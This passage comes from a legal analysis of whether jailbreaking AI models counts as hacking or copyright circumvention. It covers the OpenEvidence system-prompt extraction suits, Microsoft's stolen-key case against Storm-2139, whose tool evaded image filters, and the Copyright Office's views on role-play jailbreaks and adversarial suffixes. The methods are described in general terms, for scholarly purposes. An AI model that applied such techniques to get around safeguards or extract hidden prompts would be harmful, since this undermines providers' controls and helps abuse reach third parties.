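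A rule about output gives a sensible result in Case 1, where it would punish the would-be thief with malware but not the person with the rude poem. It is of little use in the other cases. The system prompt in Case 2 is not inherently dangerous. The person with the stolen key in Case 3 may ask only for recipes. The private files in Case 4 may be ordinary letters and tax returns, and the wrong is taking them from somebody else. Output offences can therefore deal with dangerous answers, but a rule about reach is needed to protect other people's accounts and files.

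### Bills of 2025 and 2026

Several recent bills put responsibility on the people who build or offer AI systems. Tennessee's SB 1493, from December 2025, would make it a serious felony to train a model that does certain things, such as encouraging suicide, according to the National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026). In April 2026 the Minnesota House voted 132 to 1 to ban technology that generates nude images of real people without their consent, according to AI Law Wiki's *News April 24 2026* (2026). Neither measure relies on making it an offence for users to bypass a safeguard.

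The federal bill closest to an offence of bypassing AI controls is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in the House in April. It concerns distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers, and is a response to Chinese companies that copy American models this way. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model, where the querying also meets at least one of these conditions:

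1. it circumvents technical, contractual or other access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
2. it uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials;
3. it violates terms that specifically prohibit using the model's output to build or improve another model.

The definition combines a method with a purpose. Because people rarely announce that purpose, the bill would let officials infer it from evidence such as the volume and pattern of queries, coordinated use of several accounts, and the timing of a rival model's development. They would then assess which foreign entities were responsible. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would also create a public list of those entities and authorize sanctions against them. That makes it a foreign policy measure rather than an addition to the CFAA.

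The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank IAPS. It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it. A newer, milder bipartisan bill would have NIST develop guidance on distillation attacks, Johnson (2026) reported in October in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

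The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a technology policy group, supports Huizenga's bill as a starting point but thinks its definition of extraction is too broad because it relies heavily on terms of service. The criticism is fair, since under the third condition a company's lawyers could help decide who faces sanctions by editing a contract, which is close to what Kozinski feared in *Nosal*. The bill applies only to foreign entities that train competing models, which protects ordinary users but also means that it has little to do with most jailbreaks. A foreign laboratory could fall under it by sending thousands of ordinary questions without jailbreaking the model, while an American who jailbroke the same model to write malware would not.

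## Lawsuits that have called prompts hacking

Some companies have asked courts to treat prompts as hacking under the current CFAA. The fullest attempt came from OpenEvidence, a Massachusetts company whose chatbot answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. In 2025 it sued three competitors, Pathway Medical, Doximity and Veracity Health, accusing each of improperly accessing its service to extract information.

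### The complaint against Pathway

OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), filed in a Massachusetts federal court in February, describes a service with two tiers. Members of the public can ask two questions a week. Registered healthcare providers can ask unlimited questions and use a more powerful model. To register, they enter a National Provider Identifier (NPI), a ten-digit number that the US government assigns to each provider.

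OpenEvidence alleged that Louis Mullie, Pathway's co-founder and chief medical officer, registered in September 2024 with the NPI of a medical professional in Florida. It also alleged that on or around 9 November he sent the chatbot dozens of prompts meant to extract its system prompt. Several began with an ordinary medical question, such as the side effects of a drug, and then asked for the chatbot's instructions. Mullie also typed "Haha pwned!!", which OpenEvidence presented as a taunt that showed he meant harm. But early articles on prompt injection used that phrase as sample text, so he may have copied it from an example.

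OpenEvidence sent Pathway a cease-and-desist letter on 19 December 2024. It said Pathway tried to use the service again after the letter went out, while engineers were still blocking accounts linked to Pathway. The latest attempt it gave a date for was on the day of the letter. Pathway offered only a "voluntary pause". OpenEvidence said its investigation and the new blocks cost well over $5,000, which is enough for a private CFAA suit if the court counts that kind of expense.

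OpenEvidence's hacking claim gave the court two possible grounds for finding unauthorized access. The first was the false NPI. On this theory, Mullie's access was unauthorized from the moment he registered, and the prompts were only what he did with that access. The second was the prompts themselves, which OpenEvidence said bypassed protections built into the chatbot. This second ground applies Kilovaty's theory to the facts of Case 2.

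OpenEvidence never used the phrase "exceeds authorized access" in its claim, so it did not have to show that Mullie obtained information "in the computer" that was off limits to him. But the omission also made the claim depend heavily on the NPI.

OpenEvidence compared normal testing of a competitor's chatbot to a soda maker buying and tasting a rival's drink. It compared prompt injection to sneaking onto the rival's premises, or posing as a trusted vendor, to get the recipe. The second comparison fits the false NPI better than the prompts, which were more like slyly and repeatedly asking the person at the counter for the recipe without entering the factory.

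### Pathway's answer

Pathway Medical described a much smaller event in its June 2025 *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss*. It said the main allegations concerned a single 15-minute chat. According to Pathway, Mullie, a licensed Canadian doctor with no NPI, had otherwise registered under his own name and email address. The chatbot answered his requests with variations on "This question is outside the scope of OpenEvidence", which the complaint omitted. Pathway added that OpenEvidence's own technical lead of engineering had opened a Pathway account while wrongly presenting himself as a credentialed physician.

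Pathway disputed the CFAA claim, arguing that the service was a public website, that Mullie had obtained nothing, and that OpenEvidence had not suffered the kind of harm the statute covers.

On the first point, Pathway relied on *hiQ*, the LinkedIn scraping case. Anyone could use the chatbot without a password, so Pathway argued that there was no barrier to bypass. However, the public could ask only two questions a week, and Mullie allegedly sent dozens of prompts. His account gave him access that ordinary visitors didn't have, so *hiQ* only partly supports Pathway's argument. It is also a Ninth Circuit decision, so it did not bind a court in Massachusetts.

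Pathway could have put more emphasis on how weak the identity check was. OpenEvidence called the NPI a stolen credential, but the government publishes these numbers in a searchable public registry online, so entering one doesn't prove that a person is that provider. And if Mullie did register under his own name, OpenEvidence's software accepted a name and a number that belonged to different people. Entering the NPI was closer to giving a false name on a sign-up form than to using the stolen key in Case 3, although OpenEvidence had at least tried to restrict the full service to one group of professionals.

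The cease-and-desist letter was more of a problem for Pathway. Its lawyers cited *Power Ventures* for the rule that breaking a website's terms is not enough to violate the CFAA, but Facebook won that case because Power kept accessing the site after Facebook told it by letter to stop. A court that followed *Power Ventures* might have excused the November chat and still found that Pathway broke the law if it logged in again after reading the letter.

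### Information and loss

Pathway's second argument was that the complaint described only attempts to get the system prompt. OpenEvidence did allege that Pathway had obtained at least fragments of it, but only "on information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for something they suspect but cannot yet show. It admitted that it was unclear how much Pathway had obtained. This is a little odd, since OpenEvidence ran the chatbot and had a log of the prompts. If the chatbot had revealed its system prompt in that chat, OpenEvidence should have been able to find the reply and quote it.

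Pathway's argument is strong only if the alleged hacking was the prompts rather than the registration. If Mullie was an authorized user and only the system prompt was off limits, he had to obtain at least part of it to complete the offence. But if the false NPI made him an outsider, even a correct answer about a drug's side effects was information he obtained without authorization, and it wouldn't matter that he never got the system prompt.

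A prosecutor could have charged an attempt without proving that the chatbot revealed anything, but OpenEvidence did not rely on the statute's attempt provision.

Pathway Medical argued that the chat had not slowed, altered or disrupted anything, and that a company cannot create a CFAA claim by spending money to block a competitor. Pathway was right about damage, because OpenEvidence had invoked § 1030(a)(5)(A), which bans intentional damage, but described the damage as a sum of money and did not point to any impairment of the chatbot.

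Courts disagree about whether investigation and blocking costs count as loss under the CFAA when the service was never interrupted, so OpenEvidence's $5,000 in such costs might have been enough for one judge and not another. Its claim that it had lost customers to a copycat product was weaker, since the CFAA counts lost revenue only when it results from an interruption of service.

### How the three suits ended

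The court never decided Pathway's motion, because OpenEvidence dropped the suit after Doximity, which runs a professional network for doctors, bought Pathway in July 2025 in a deal worth $36.3 million. OpenEvidence was already suing Doximity. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*, on the legal website Legal.io, describes the June complaint, which accused Doximity's engineers of posing as doctors to get proprietary code out of the chatbot. The Pathway dismissal, in October, was without prejudice, meaning OpenEvidence could bring the claims again. OpenEvidence said it would be more efficient to pursue them in the Doximity case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025).

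The Veracity case, in California, ended at about the same time. OpenEvidence had accused Veracity of breaking its terms of service to access the chatbot and take information from it. The two sides told the court on 31 October that they had settled, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

Only the Doximity case got as far as a ruling on the CFAA claim. Doximity (2026) told investors in a quarterly report that OpenEvidence amended its complaint on 29 October 2025 to add Pathway as a defendant. The amended complaint alleged violation of the CFAA, breach of contract, unjust enrichment and trespass to chattels. OpenEvidence dropped the trade secret claim, which had been central to the Pathway suit. It therefore no longer had to prove that its system prompt was a valuable secret, but it still had to prove unauthorized access.

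On 22 January 2026 the judge dismissed the trespass claim and let the others, including the CFAA claim, proceed. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they support a plausible claim. Doximity reported the outcome without the judge's reasons. The CFAA claim could have survived on the alleged impersonation of doctors alone, so the ruling is poor evidence that a court has accepted prompts as a form of hacking. But it shows that a CFAA claim about a chatbot can get past this stage, which gives a plaintiff considerable leverage because the next stage is expensive.

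Doximity had meanwhile brought its own claims for false advertising and defamation, accusing OpenEvidence of trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition", as quoted in Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025). The judge paused the case for mediation in June 2026, and *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reported a settlement in October.

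Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, likens the alleged prompts to the truth serum in old spy films and says the Pathway case left the key issues unresolved. A truth serum makes someone reveal a secret without a break-in, so the comparison fits a theory of stolen secrets better than one of unauthorized access.

### Microsoft and the stolen keys

Microsoft had stronger facts when it sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia federal court in December 2024. Its Azure OpenAI Service lets businesses use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's servers. Each customer's software identifies itself with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. Microsoft alleged that the defendants had stolen keys from paying customers and built tools that let other people generate images with them.

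One of the tools, a program called de3u, let users type a description of the image they wanted. A relay server then passed the request to Microsoft with a stolen key attached, so it appeared to come from the real customer. According to Microsoft, de3u also had features for getting around the filters that block or rewrite harmful requests.

Besides the CFAA claim, Microsoft sued under racketeering, trademark and copyright law, and under Virginia law for trespass to chattels and interference with its contracts. The court granted a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named the group Storm-2139 and identified four of the defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said people had used the service to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things. It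 had also traced two members to Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations.

The CFAA claim depends almost entirely on the use of other people's keys. Even if de3u had left the filters alone and its users had requested only harmless images, they would still have been using those keys to enter a service they had no permission to use. If the defendants had instead used the same tricks against the filters from accounts they had opened and paid for themselves, Microsoft would have had to argue that a filter closes off part of the computer to a paying customer. That argument would have faced all the difficulties of Case 1.

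The filters still mattered to the case. People wanted the service partly because it evaded them, and the harmful images gave Microsoft a good reason to ask for urgent action. But the early orders do not establish that evading a filter is unauthorized access. The defendants were still anonymous when the court issued the first order, and nobody was there to argue that using the keys and evading the filters are separate questions.

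### OpenAI and the *New York Times*

OpenAI used the word "hack" for something much closer to ordinary prompting. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and its complaint included examples of a model reproducing long passages of *Times* articles. In February 2024 OpenAI told the New York federal court that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". It said that producing the examples had taken tens of thousands of attempts, and that the prompts were deceptive, exploited a bug and broke its terms of use. A lawyer for the *Times* replied that the newspaper had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying.

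OpenAI made this accusation in a motion to dismiss parts of the copyright case. It did not bring a CFAA claim in that motion or seek a remedy for the alleged hacking. It argued that no normal customer would get the reproduced articles, which is an argument about what ChatGPT usually does rather than who may use it. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims proceed in a ruling that did not concern unauthorized access.

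If OpenAI had sued under the CFAA, it would have had one advantage over a provider in Case 1, because the articles existed before anyone typed a prompt. But OpenAI would have been accusing the *Times* of stealing articles the newspaper already owned. The episode also shows how a broad hacking rule would help a company accused of wrongdoing, since the people who most need to push a model into unusual answers are often trying to find out what its maker put into it.

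### The test case nobody has brought

No American prosecutor appears to have charged anyone with unauthorized access for a jailbreak alone, and no American court appears to have held that jailbreaking alone is unauthorized access. The Justice Department's guidance makes such a charge unlikely, and prosecutors have little need for it. If someone uses a jailbroken model to commit fraud, prosecutors can charge the fraud, which a jury will understand more easily than a dispute about classifiers.

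Providers have their own reasons not to sue over most jailbreaks. They can close an account in minutes at almost no cost, while a lawsuit takes years, requires proof of a $5,000 loss, and lets the defendant's lawyers demand documents about how the safeguards work and how often they fail.

The cases that do reach court are therefore unusual. OpenEvidence was fighting competitors and could point to false medical credentials. Microsoft was pursuing a group that allegedly sold access with stolen keys. In both disputes, the plaintiffs' lawyers led with their best facts, which concerned how the defendants got in. A clean test would need the facts of Case 1 and a customer who had signed up under a real name.

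The next ruling will more likely come from another lawsuit between competitors, because a company can lose business when a rival prompts its model but rarely does when a hobbyist does the same. The defendant would then have a commercial motive and perhaps a false name. Because the CFAA's words mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases, a careless opinion against that defendant could also make criminals of customers who had no commercial motive and used their real names.

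## Whether a guardrail is an access control under copyright law

A company that cannot prove a CFAA violation may still have a claim under copyright law. Section 1201 of the Copyright Act, which Congress added through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, makes it illegal to get around digital locks on copyrighted works. OpenEvidence included a Section 1201 claim in its suit against Pathway, but the suit ended before the judge considered that claim.

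A provider has good reasons to prefer this law. It does not depend on what "authorization" to use a computer means, and it has no $5,000 threshold for bringing a suit. A successful plaintiff can choose damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention instead of proving what it lost. If every jailbreak counted as a separate act, a user with a hundred jailbreaks could owe up to $250,000. Anyone who violates the section willfully and for commercial advantage or private gain also commits a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison for a first offence.

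### Weak locks and open doors

Section 1201(a)(1) prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Under the statute, to circumvent a measure is to descramble or decrypt the work, or otherwise to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure effectively controls access if, in its ordinary operation, people must apply "information, or a process or a treatment", with the owner's authority, to gain access to the work. For example, a password is information and decryption is a process.

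Courts haven't read the word "effectively" to exclude locks that are easy to break, although it seems to. The leading case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, concerned the encryption on film DVDs. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, and two people he had met online took apart the software of a licensed DVD player and wrote DeCSS, a small program that decrypts the discs. Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, put the program on his website, and eight film studios sued.

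The defence argued that the encryption, with keys only 40 bits long, was too weak to control access effectively. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, ruled that a measure is effective if it controls access when it works as intended. Otherwise, he reasoned, the law would protect only measures that nobody could break, which don't need protection. The Second Circuit upheld his order against Corley in 2001, in an appeal that was mostly about free speech. Showing that a guardrail was easy to defeat therefore doesn't help a jailbreaker's defence.

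An access control can be weak, but it has to restrict access to the work. Lexmark sold printers that would run only if a chip on the toner cartridge completed a secret handshake. Static Control sold chips that imitated the handshake so that other companies could supply cartridges. Lexmark sued, arguing that the handshake controlled access to the program that ran the printer. The Sixth Circuit disagreed in 2004, because anyone who bought a printer could read the program straight from the printer's memory. The court compared the handshake to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock.

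### Whether the lock must protect against infringement

Someone who gets malware out of a chatbot doesn't normally infringe anyone's copyright. Appeals courts disagree on whether that matters.

In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a maker of garage door openers sued over a rival's universal remote that could open the doors without following Chamberlain's system of constantly changing codes. The Federal Circuit held that Section 1201 covers only circumvention reasonably related to the rights that copyright protects. Homeowners were free to run the software in the openers they had bought, so the remote did not help anyone infringe. The court worried that a manufacturer could otherwise add a trivial lock and a little copyrighted code to any product to shut out competitors.

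In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), the Ninth Circuit refused to follow *Chamberlain*. MDY sold Glider, a bot that played the early levels of Blizzard's online game *World of Warcraft* for its owner. Blizzard used a program called Warden to detect bots and disconnect their users, and MDY redesigned Glider to escape detection. The court found that players who used Glider had broken Blizzard's rules but had not infringed its copyright. It still held MDY liable for selling a tool that got around Warden, because it read Section 1201 as creating a separate right that doesn't depend on infringement. A provider suing in California therefore wouldn't have to connect a jailbreak to copyright infringement.

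A Section 1201 claim would still need a copyrighted work. *MDY* helps providers somewhat on this point. The court found that Warden didn't control access to the game's code, images and sounds, because players already had those on their own hard drives. But it did control access to the experience of moving through the game world, which players could have only while connected to Blizzard's servers. A provider could argue that Section 1201 likewise protects text its servers produce during a conversation.

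But Blizzard's writers and artists had designed the game world, and Blizzard owned the copyright in it. American law gives copyright only to human authors, and a chatbot's answer usually has no human author. The provider would have a stronger argument if it said the guardrail controls access to something else, such as its software or its system prompt.

### The Register's findings

Every three years, the Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office, recommends temporary exemptions from the ban on circumvention, and the Librarian of Congress decides whether to adopt them. In the round that ended in October 2024, supporters including the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, and a group of academics sought an exemption for research into whether generative AI systems are trustworthy. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register, Shira Perlmutter,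 concluded that the methods the researchers described probably don't involve circumvention at all.

Perlmutter found that one of those methods, opening a new account after a ban, is not circumvention even if it breaks the provider's terms, because a log-in system is working as intended when someone enters valid credentials. She added that she was not endorsing the conduct. She relied in part on *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), in which a company was accused of entering a competitor's service with someone else's password. The court dismissed the Section 1201 claim but let the CFAA claim proceed. Using the stolen key in Case 3, an easy case under hacking law, may therefore not violate Section 1201.

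Researchers also face rate limits, which stop users from sending too many requests in a short time. Perlmutter thought these were not access controls because they require users to hold back, whereas the definition covers measures that require people to apply information, a process or a treatment to gain access. OpenAI's documentation showed programmers how to space out their requests to avoid the limit.

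She divided guardrails into filters, system prompts and training, and found that none of them effectively controls access. Users don't have to apply any special information or process to reach the system or its output, because "a near infinite variety of prompts" will pass the filters. She also thought the line between permitted and forbidden prompts was badly defined. One paper in the record found that OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody was attacking them. In a sample of 200 requests, filters built with Nvidia's software blocked nearly all the harmful ones but also 2 to 5% of the helpful ones.

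Perlmutter then asked whether a jailbreak prompt would be circumvention even if guardrails were access controls. She distinguished such a prompt from jailbreaking a phone, in which the owner gets into the operating system to install software the phone would otherwise reject. A chatbot processes a jailbreak prompt like any other prompt. Her example was a model that refused a question about malware but answered when the user hid it in a role-play. The user may "avoid the intent of the algorithmic safeguards", she wrote, but she found nothing in the record to indicate that the prompt disabled or impaired them. If the provider then punishes the user, it does so under its terms of service.

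Perlmutter thought the closest example to traditional circumvention was the string of seemingly random characters that some researchers add to a prompt to defeat refusal training. But she doubted that such a string bypasses the training any more than a cleverly worded question does, or even an innocent question that happens to get a forbidden answer. Kilovaty treats such a string as good evidence that the user meant to break in.

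She reached the same conclusion about fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a provider's model further on their own examples. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the customer doesn't intend it to, so she thought the original training was unlikely to count as an effective control.

### Hidden system prompts

The argument about the near infinite variety of prompts has a weakness, because most of those prompts produce things like recipes and essays, not the material that the guardrail holds back. This hardly matters if the protected work is the model's software, since every customer uses the software anyway. The argument then resembles the one in *Lexmark*, where the work was accessible by another route. But if the protected work is the system prompt, those ordinary requests won't reveal it.

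The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult on exemptions, was more willing than she was to see prompts that extract a system prompt as circumvention. Case 2 certainly supports that view best, because a person usually wrote the system prompt and the operator probably owns the copyright if the text is longer than a few words.

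The operator would still have to show that a technological measure protects the system prompt, and often the only protection is a sentence telling the model not to repeat it. A separate filter that checks each answer for passages from the prompt would be much more likely to qualify. If an operator publishes its system prompt, as Anthropic does, anyone can read the text without bypassing any such measure.

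A provider may also use filters to stop a model from repeating news articles from its training data. But a filter counts as an access control only if people need the copyright owner's authority to get past it, and the provider rarely owns the copyright in those articles.

### What legal weight the findings carry

Courts do not have to follow the Register's reading of the statute. An exemption in the Librarian's final rule has the force of law, but the Library of Congress adopted none for AI research in 2024, which leaves only the Register's reasoning. Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* in June 2024, judges have had to interpret federal statutes for themselves, and they give weight to an agency's view only to the extent that they find its reasoning persuasive.

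Courts can review exemptions that the Librarian grants. In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld one for repairing medical devices, finding that the Library had reasonably concluded that the access it allowed was likely fair use, according to Mealey's *D.C. Circuit Affirms Medical Device Repair Exemption For DMCA* (2026). A provider suing a jailbreaker would be asking a judge to decide what Section 1201 means, not to review something the Library had done, and the judge would be free to disagree with Perlmutter.

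She also worded her conclusion cautiously. Working from a record with few examples, she wrote that jailbreaking "does not seem to qualify as circumvention". The filters in that record are now old, but later improvements do not necessarily undermine her conclusion, because whether Section 1201 applies does not depend on how strong an access control is.

The proposed exemption for AI security research was denied because the Register thought the researchers didn't need it and saw little evidence that Section 1201 had deterred them. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) described the outcome as a denial, which could wrongly suggest that the government had found the research illegal. An exemption would still have made the researchers safer, because a judge could disagree with the Register about guardrails.

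The recommendation might be most useful to a defendant in a criminal case. Prosecutors would have to prove the violation was willful, which is hard if the defendant relied on the Copyright Office's published view of the law.

### Robots.txt and SearchGuard

Two later rulings on web scraping, both from federal judges in New York, help show what kind of measure counts as an access control. In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, dismissed a Section 1201 claim by Ziff Davis, the publisher of PCMag and IGN. Its websites used robots.txt, a file listing pages that automated visitors should not copy. Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI's software copied its articles despite the file.

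Stein compared robots.txt to a sign asking people to "keep off the grass". A program can ignore the request and read the pages without applying any information or process. He also held that ignoring a request is not circumvention, which requires an act that disables or voids the measure, such as decrypting a work or breaking into a computer.

Ziff Davis had cited a 2007 case, *Healthcare Advocates*, in which robots.txt did count as an access control. Stein explained that the file in that case kept people from seeing old versions of a website in the Wayback Machine, an internet archive. Whether a measure controls access can therefore depend on how other software responds to it.

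The other ruling, described in Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*, came in 2026. Google protects its search results with SearchGuard, a system that uses automated tests and CAPTCHAs to keep bots out. The results include excerpts from Reddit posts. Reddit alleges that SerpApi sells a tool that gets past SearchGuard by imitating human visitors, and that Perplexity used it to collect Reddit's content.

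The defendants argued that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that any human can read. The judge disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a facial recognition system that opens the door of a house to residents but not to other visitors. The judge let most of Reddit's Section 1201 claims proceed, but had to assume Reddit's allegations were true, and Reddit may not be able to prove them. The judge didn't resolve the disagreement between *Chamberlain* and *MDY*, because Reddit had shown a sufficient link to infringement either way.

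Google had less success with its own suit against SerpApi, which a California judge dismissed but allowed Google to refile, according to a July 2026 post in Techdirt's *dmca 1201* archive. Loeb & Loeb attribute the dismissal to Google's failure to describe its licence terms. Reddit, by contrast, had explained how its agreement with Google restricted use of its content and required protection against unauthorized access. A company that controls access to other people's works therefore has to show that the copyright owners approved the access control. AI companies would find that hard, because they often trained their models without asking the owners.

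The *Reddit* ruling also widens the gap between copyright law and hacking law. Kerr would call a CAPTCHA a speed bump under hacking law, but it may be a protected access control under Section 1201 if there is a copyrighted work behind it.

### Guardrails compared with the two measures

Robots.txt works only if the visitor cooperates, while SearchGuard withholds the page until the visitor passes a test. A classifier is more like SearchGuard because it blocks a prompt or an answer whether or not the user cooperates. An instruction in a system prompt is harder to categorize. It is only a request, like robots.txt, but it is addressed to the provider's own model rather than the user. As long as the model follows the instruction, the user can't get the withheld text by ignoring it.

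The argument that guardrails check requests rather than people helps a jailbreaker under *Van Buren* but not under Section 1201, which is about access to a work. SearchGuard and Warden both looked for signs of a bot and didn't check anyone's identity.

If the *Reddit* ruling is right, Perlmutter's point that a chatbot processes jailbreak prompts like any others becomes less convincing, because Google's servers also treat a well-disguised bot like any other visitor. A provider could argue that hiding a forbidden question in a role-play is also a disguise. The user could cite older rulings, which Perlmutter discusses, that deception alone isn't the kind of circumvention Congress meant to prohibit. Those rulings mostly concern people who entered working passwords, so they don't settle whether deceiving a filter is circumvention.

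The definition of access control gives the user a better defence. A human visitor can get through SearchGuard with Google's approval by passing its tests. A provider gives nobody a phrase that unlocks a refused answer, so it's difficult to say what "information" the guardrail requires users to apply. On this reading, the law would protect a measure that lets some people through but not one that blocks everyone, and a judge might reject the reading because that result is odd.

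A provider could avoid the difficulty by putting the material behind an identity check, as OpenAI does with its programme for security professionals. Approved users would then have authorized access, and anyone who got past the check by tampering with it would be circumventing an access control, though someone who jailbroke the public model would not be.

For Case 1, however, the simplest defence is that the only copyrighted thing behind the guardrail is the model's software, which every customer already uses. Even the Ninth Circuit, which doesn't require a link to infringement, would still require a copyrighted work.

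The private letters and photographs in Case 4 are copyrighted, usually by the people who wrote or took them. The victim's log-in also protects the files in the way the statute describes. But the assistant has already logged in with the victim's real credentials, so a court that followed *I.M.S.* might say the attacker misused the log-in rather than bypassing it. The attacker in the worst of the four cases could therefore escape liability under Section 1201.

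### The 2027 rulemaking

The U.S. Copyright Office opened its next review of exemptions in June 2026, set 24 August as the deadline for petitions, and published its proposals on 28 October. According to the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair, which faces a full review after opponents objected. The Office grouped that exemption and the requests for new or broader ones into ten classes. Supporters have until 7 December to comment, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March. The exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

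Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, names six of the ten classes, which cover captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, repair and two kinds of video game use. None of the six is for AI research. The Register also plans to renew the exemption for good-faith security research. That exemption may help people who look for security flaws, but the researchers who petitioned in 2024 also wanted to test for problems such as bias.

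The October notice does mention AI in connection with an existing exemption for academic text and data mining. Publishers raised concerns, but the Office said that researchers at nonprofit institutions may break digital locks to compile training data for AI models, within the exemption's limits. The exemption covers copying books and films to build a model and does not address bypassing a finished model's guardrails.

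An exemption would not protect someone who distributes a jailbreaking tool. Section 1201 separately bans trafficking in products and services for circumvention, the ban that Corley and MDY violated. The Librarian cannot make exceptions to that ban, as the Federal Register's *Exemption to prohibition on circumvention of copyright protection systems for access control* (2021) explains. If a court decided that guardrails are access controls, a researcher with an exemption could lawfully jailbreak a model but might still break the law by giving colleagues a program that does it.

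## Who is liable when a jailbroken model causes harm

The CFAA and Section 1201 both concern what a user did to a provider or a copyright owner. When a jailbroken model's answer helps to injure someone else, the question is whether the provider must compensate that person. The provider then has a reason to call the user a hacker, since people tend to blame a break-in on the intruder rather than the owner.

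### Trespassers and the people they hurt

Courts decide separately whether a user violated the CFAA and whether a provider owes an injured person compensation. The CFAA case depends on whether the user had permission, while the suit against the provider depends on whether the provider's carelessness or a defect in its product helped cause the injury. A user may have had no right to an answer even if the provider should have made it much harder to get. The user's conviction wouldn't bind the injured person, who wasn't a party to the criminal case.

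For decades, courts have held that a trespasser's wrongdoing does not necessarily free a property owner from liability. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), the D.C. Circuit held a landlord liable after an intruder assaulted and robbed a tenant in the hallway of her Washington apartment building. The landlord had once kept a doorman at the main entrance but had let that protection lapse, even as crime in the building increased. The ruling relied on a landlord's special duty to tenants, so it supports a subscriber's suit against an AI company more than a stranger's.

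Treating jailbreaking as unauthorized access could prevent a user who jailbreaks a model and gets hurt by following its answer from recovering compensation. Some states refuse compensation to people injured through their own serious crimes. New York's highest court did so in *Barker v. Kallash* (1984), in which a teenager sued over injuries from a pipe bomb he had been making. California's rule for negligence suits is narrower and applies only if the plaintiff has been convicted of a felony that contributed to the injury. A first offence under § 1030(a)(2) is normally a misdemeanor, so most jailbreakers would keep their claims in California, but they might lose them elsewhere if jailbreaking became a crime.

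### Negligence and misuse by other people

According to an analysis of *AB 316*, a 2025 California bill on AI and liability, a plaintiff in a negligence case must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach was both the actual and the proximate cause of the injury. Proximate cause means the breach is linked closely enough to the injury for the law to hold the defendant responsible.

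People generally have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crimes, but they do have a duty not to create a danger themselves, which can include the danger that other people will behave badly. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers raced after him, and one of them forced another motorist off the road and killed him. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because its contest had encouraged the race.

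A provider would argue that it was a bystander who failed to stop a criminal. The injured person would reply that the provider's own model wrote the instructions. That reply is persuasive if the model gave the user real help, but much less so if the user could have found the same instructions with a web search. In that case, the provider could also argue that its model made no difference to the outcome.

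A successful jailbreak does not prove that the provider was careless, because negligence law requires only reasonable care. But the UK AI Security Institute's tests showed that some systems are much easier to jailbreak than others. If the provider's system was one of the weak ones, a plaintiff's lawyer would show the jury that comparison.

A provider is more likely to be liable for a well-known jailbreak than for a weak guardrail alone. Once a method has been public for months, the provider has had warning and time to respond, like a shop that knows about a wet floor. It's less clear how long a provider may reasonably take, or whether it must block every variation on a published method. Courts would probably expect a faster response where the forbidden answers could get someone killed.

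The provider's liability also depends on the type of harm. California courts seldom allow negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court rejected such claims by businesses that lost customers when a gas leak emptied a Los Angeles neighbourhood. If a subscriber used code written by a jailbroken model to steal money from a stranger's bank account, a court might treat that loss the same way and reject the stranger's claim against the provider, however bad its filters were.

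### When the user's crime is a superseding cause

A superseding cause is a later act by someone else that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. This is the doctrine a provider would most like to invoke by calling the jailbreaker a hacker.

A defendant does not escape liability merely because someone else committed a crime. California's standard jury instructions require a defendant who blames another person's crime to prove that it could not reasonably have foreseen that someone would take advantage of the situation to commit that type of act. Under a similar rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law that courts often follow, an act does not excuse the defendant, even if it is a crime, when the chance of that act is part of what made the defendant's conduct negligent.

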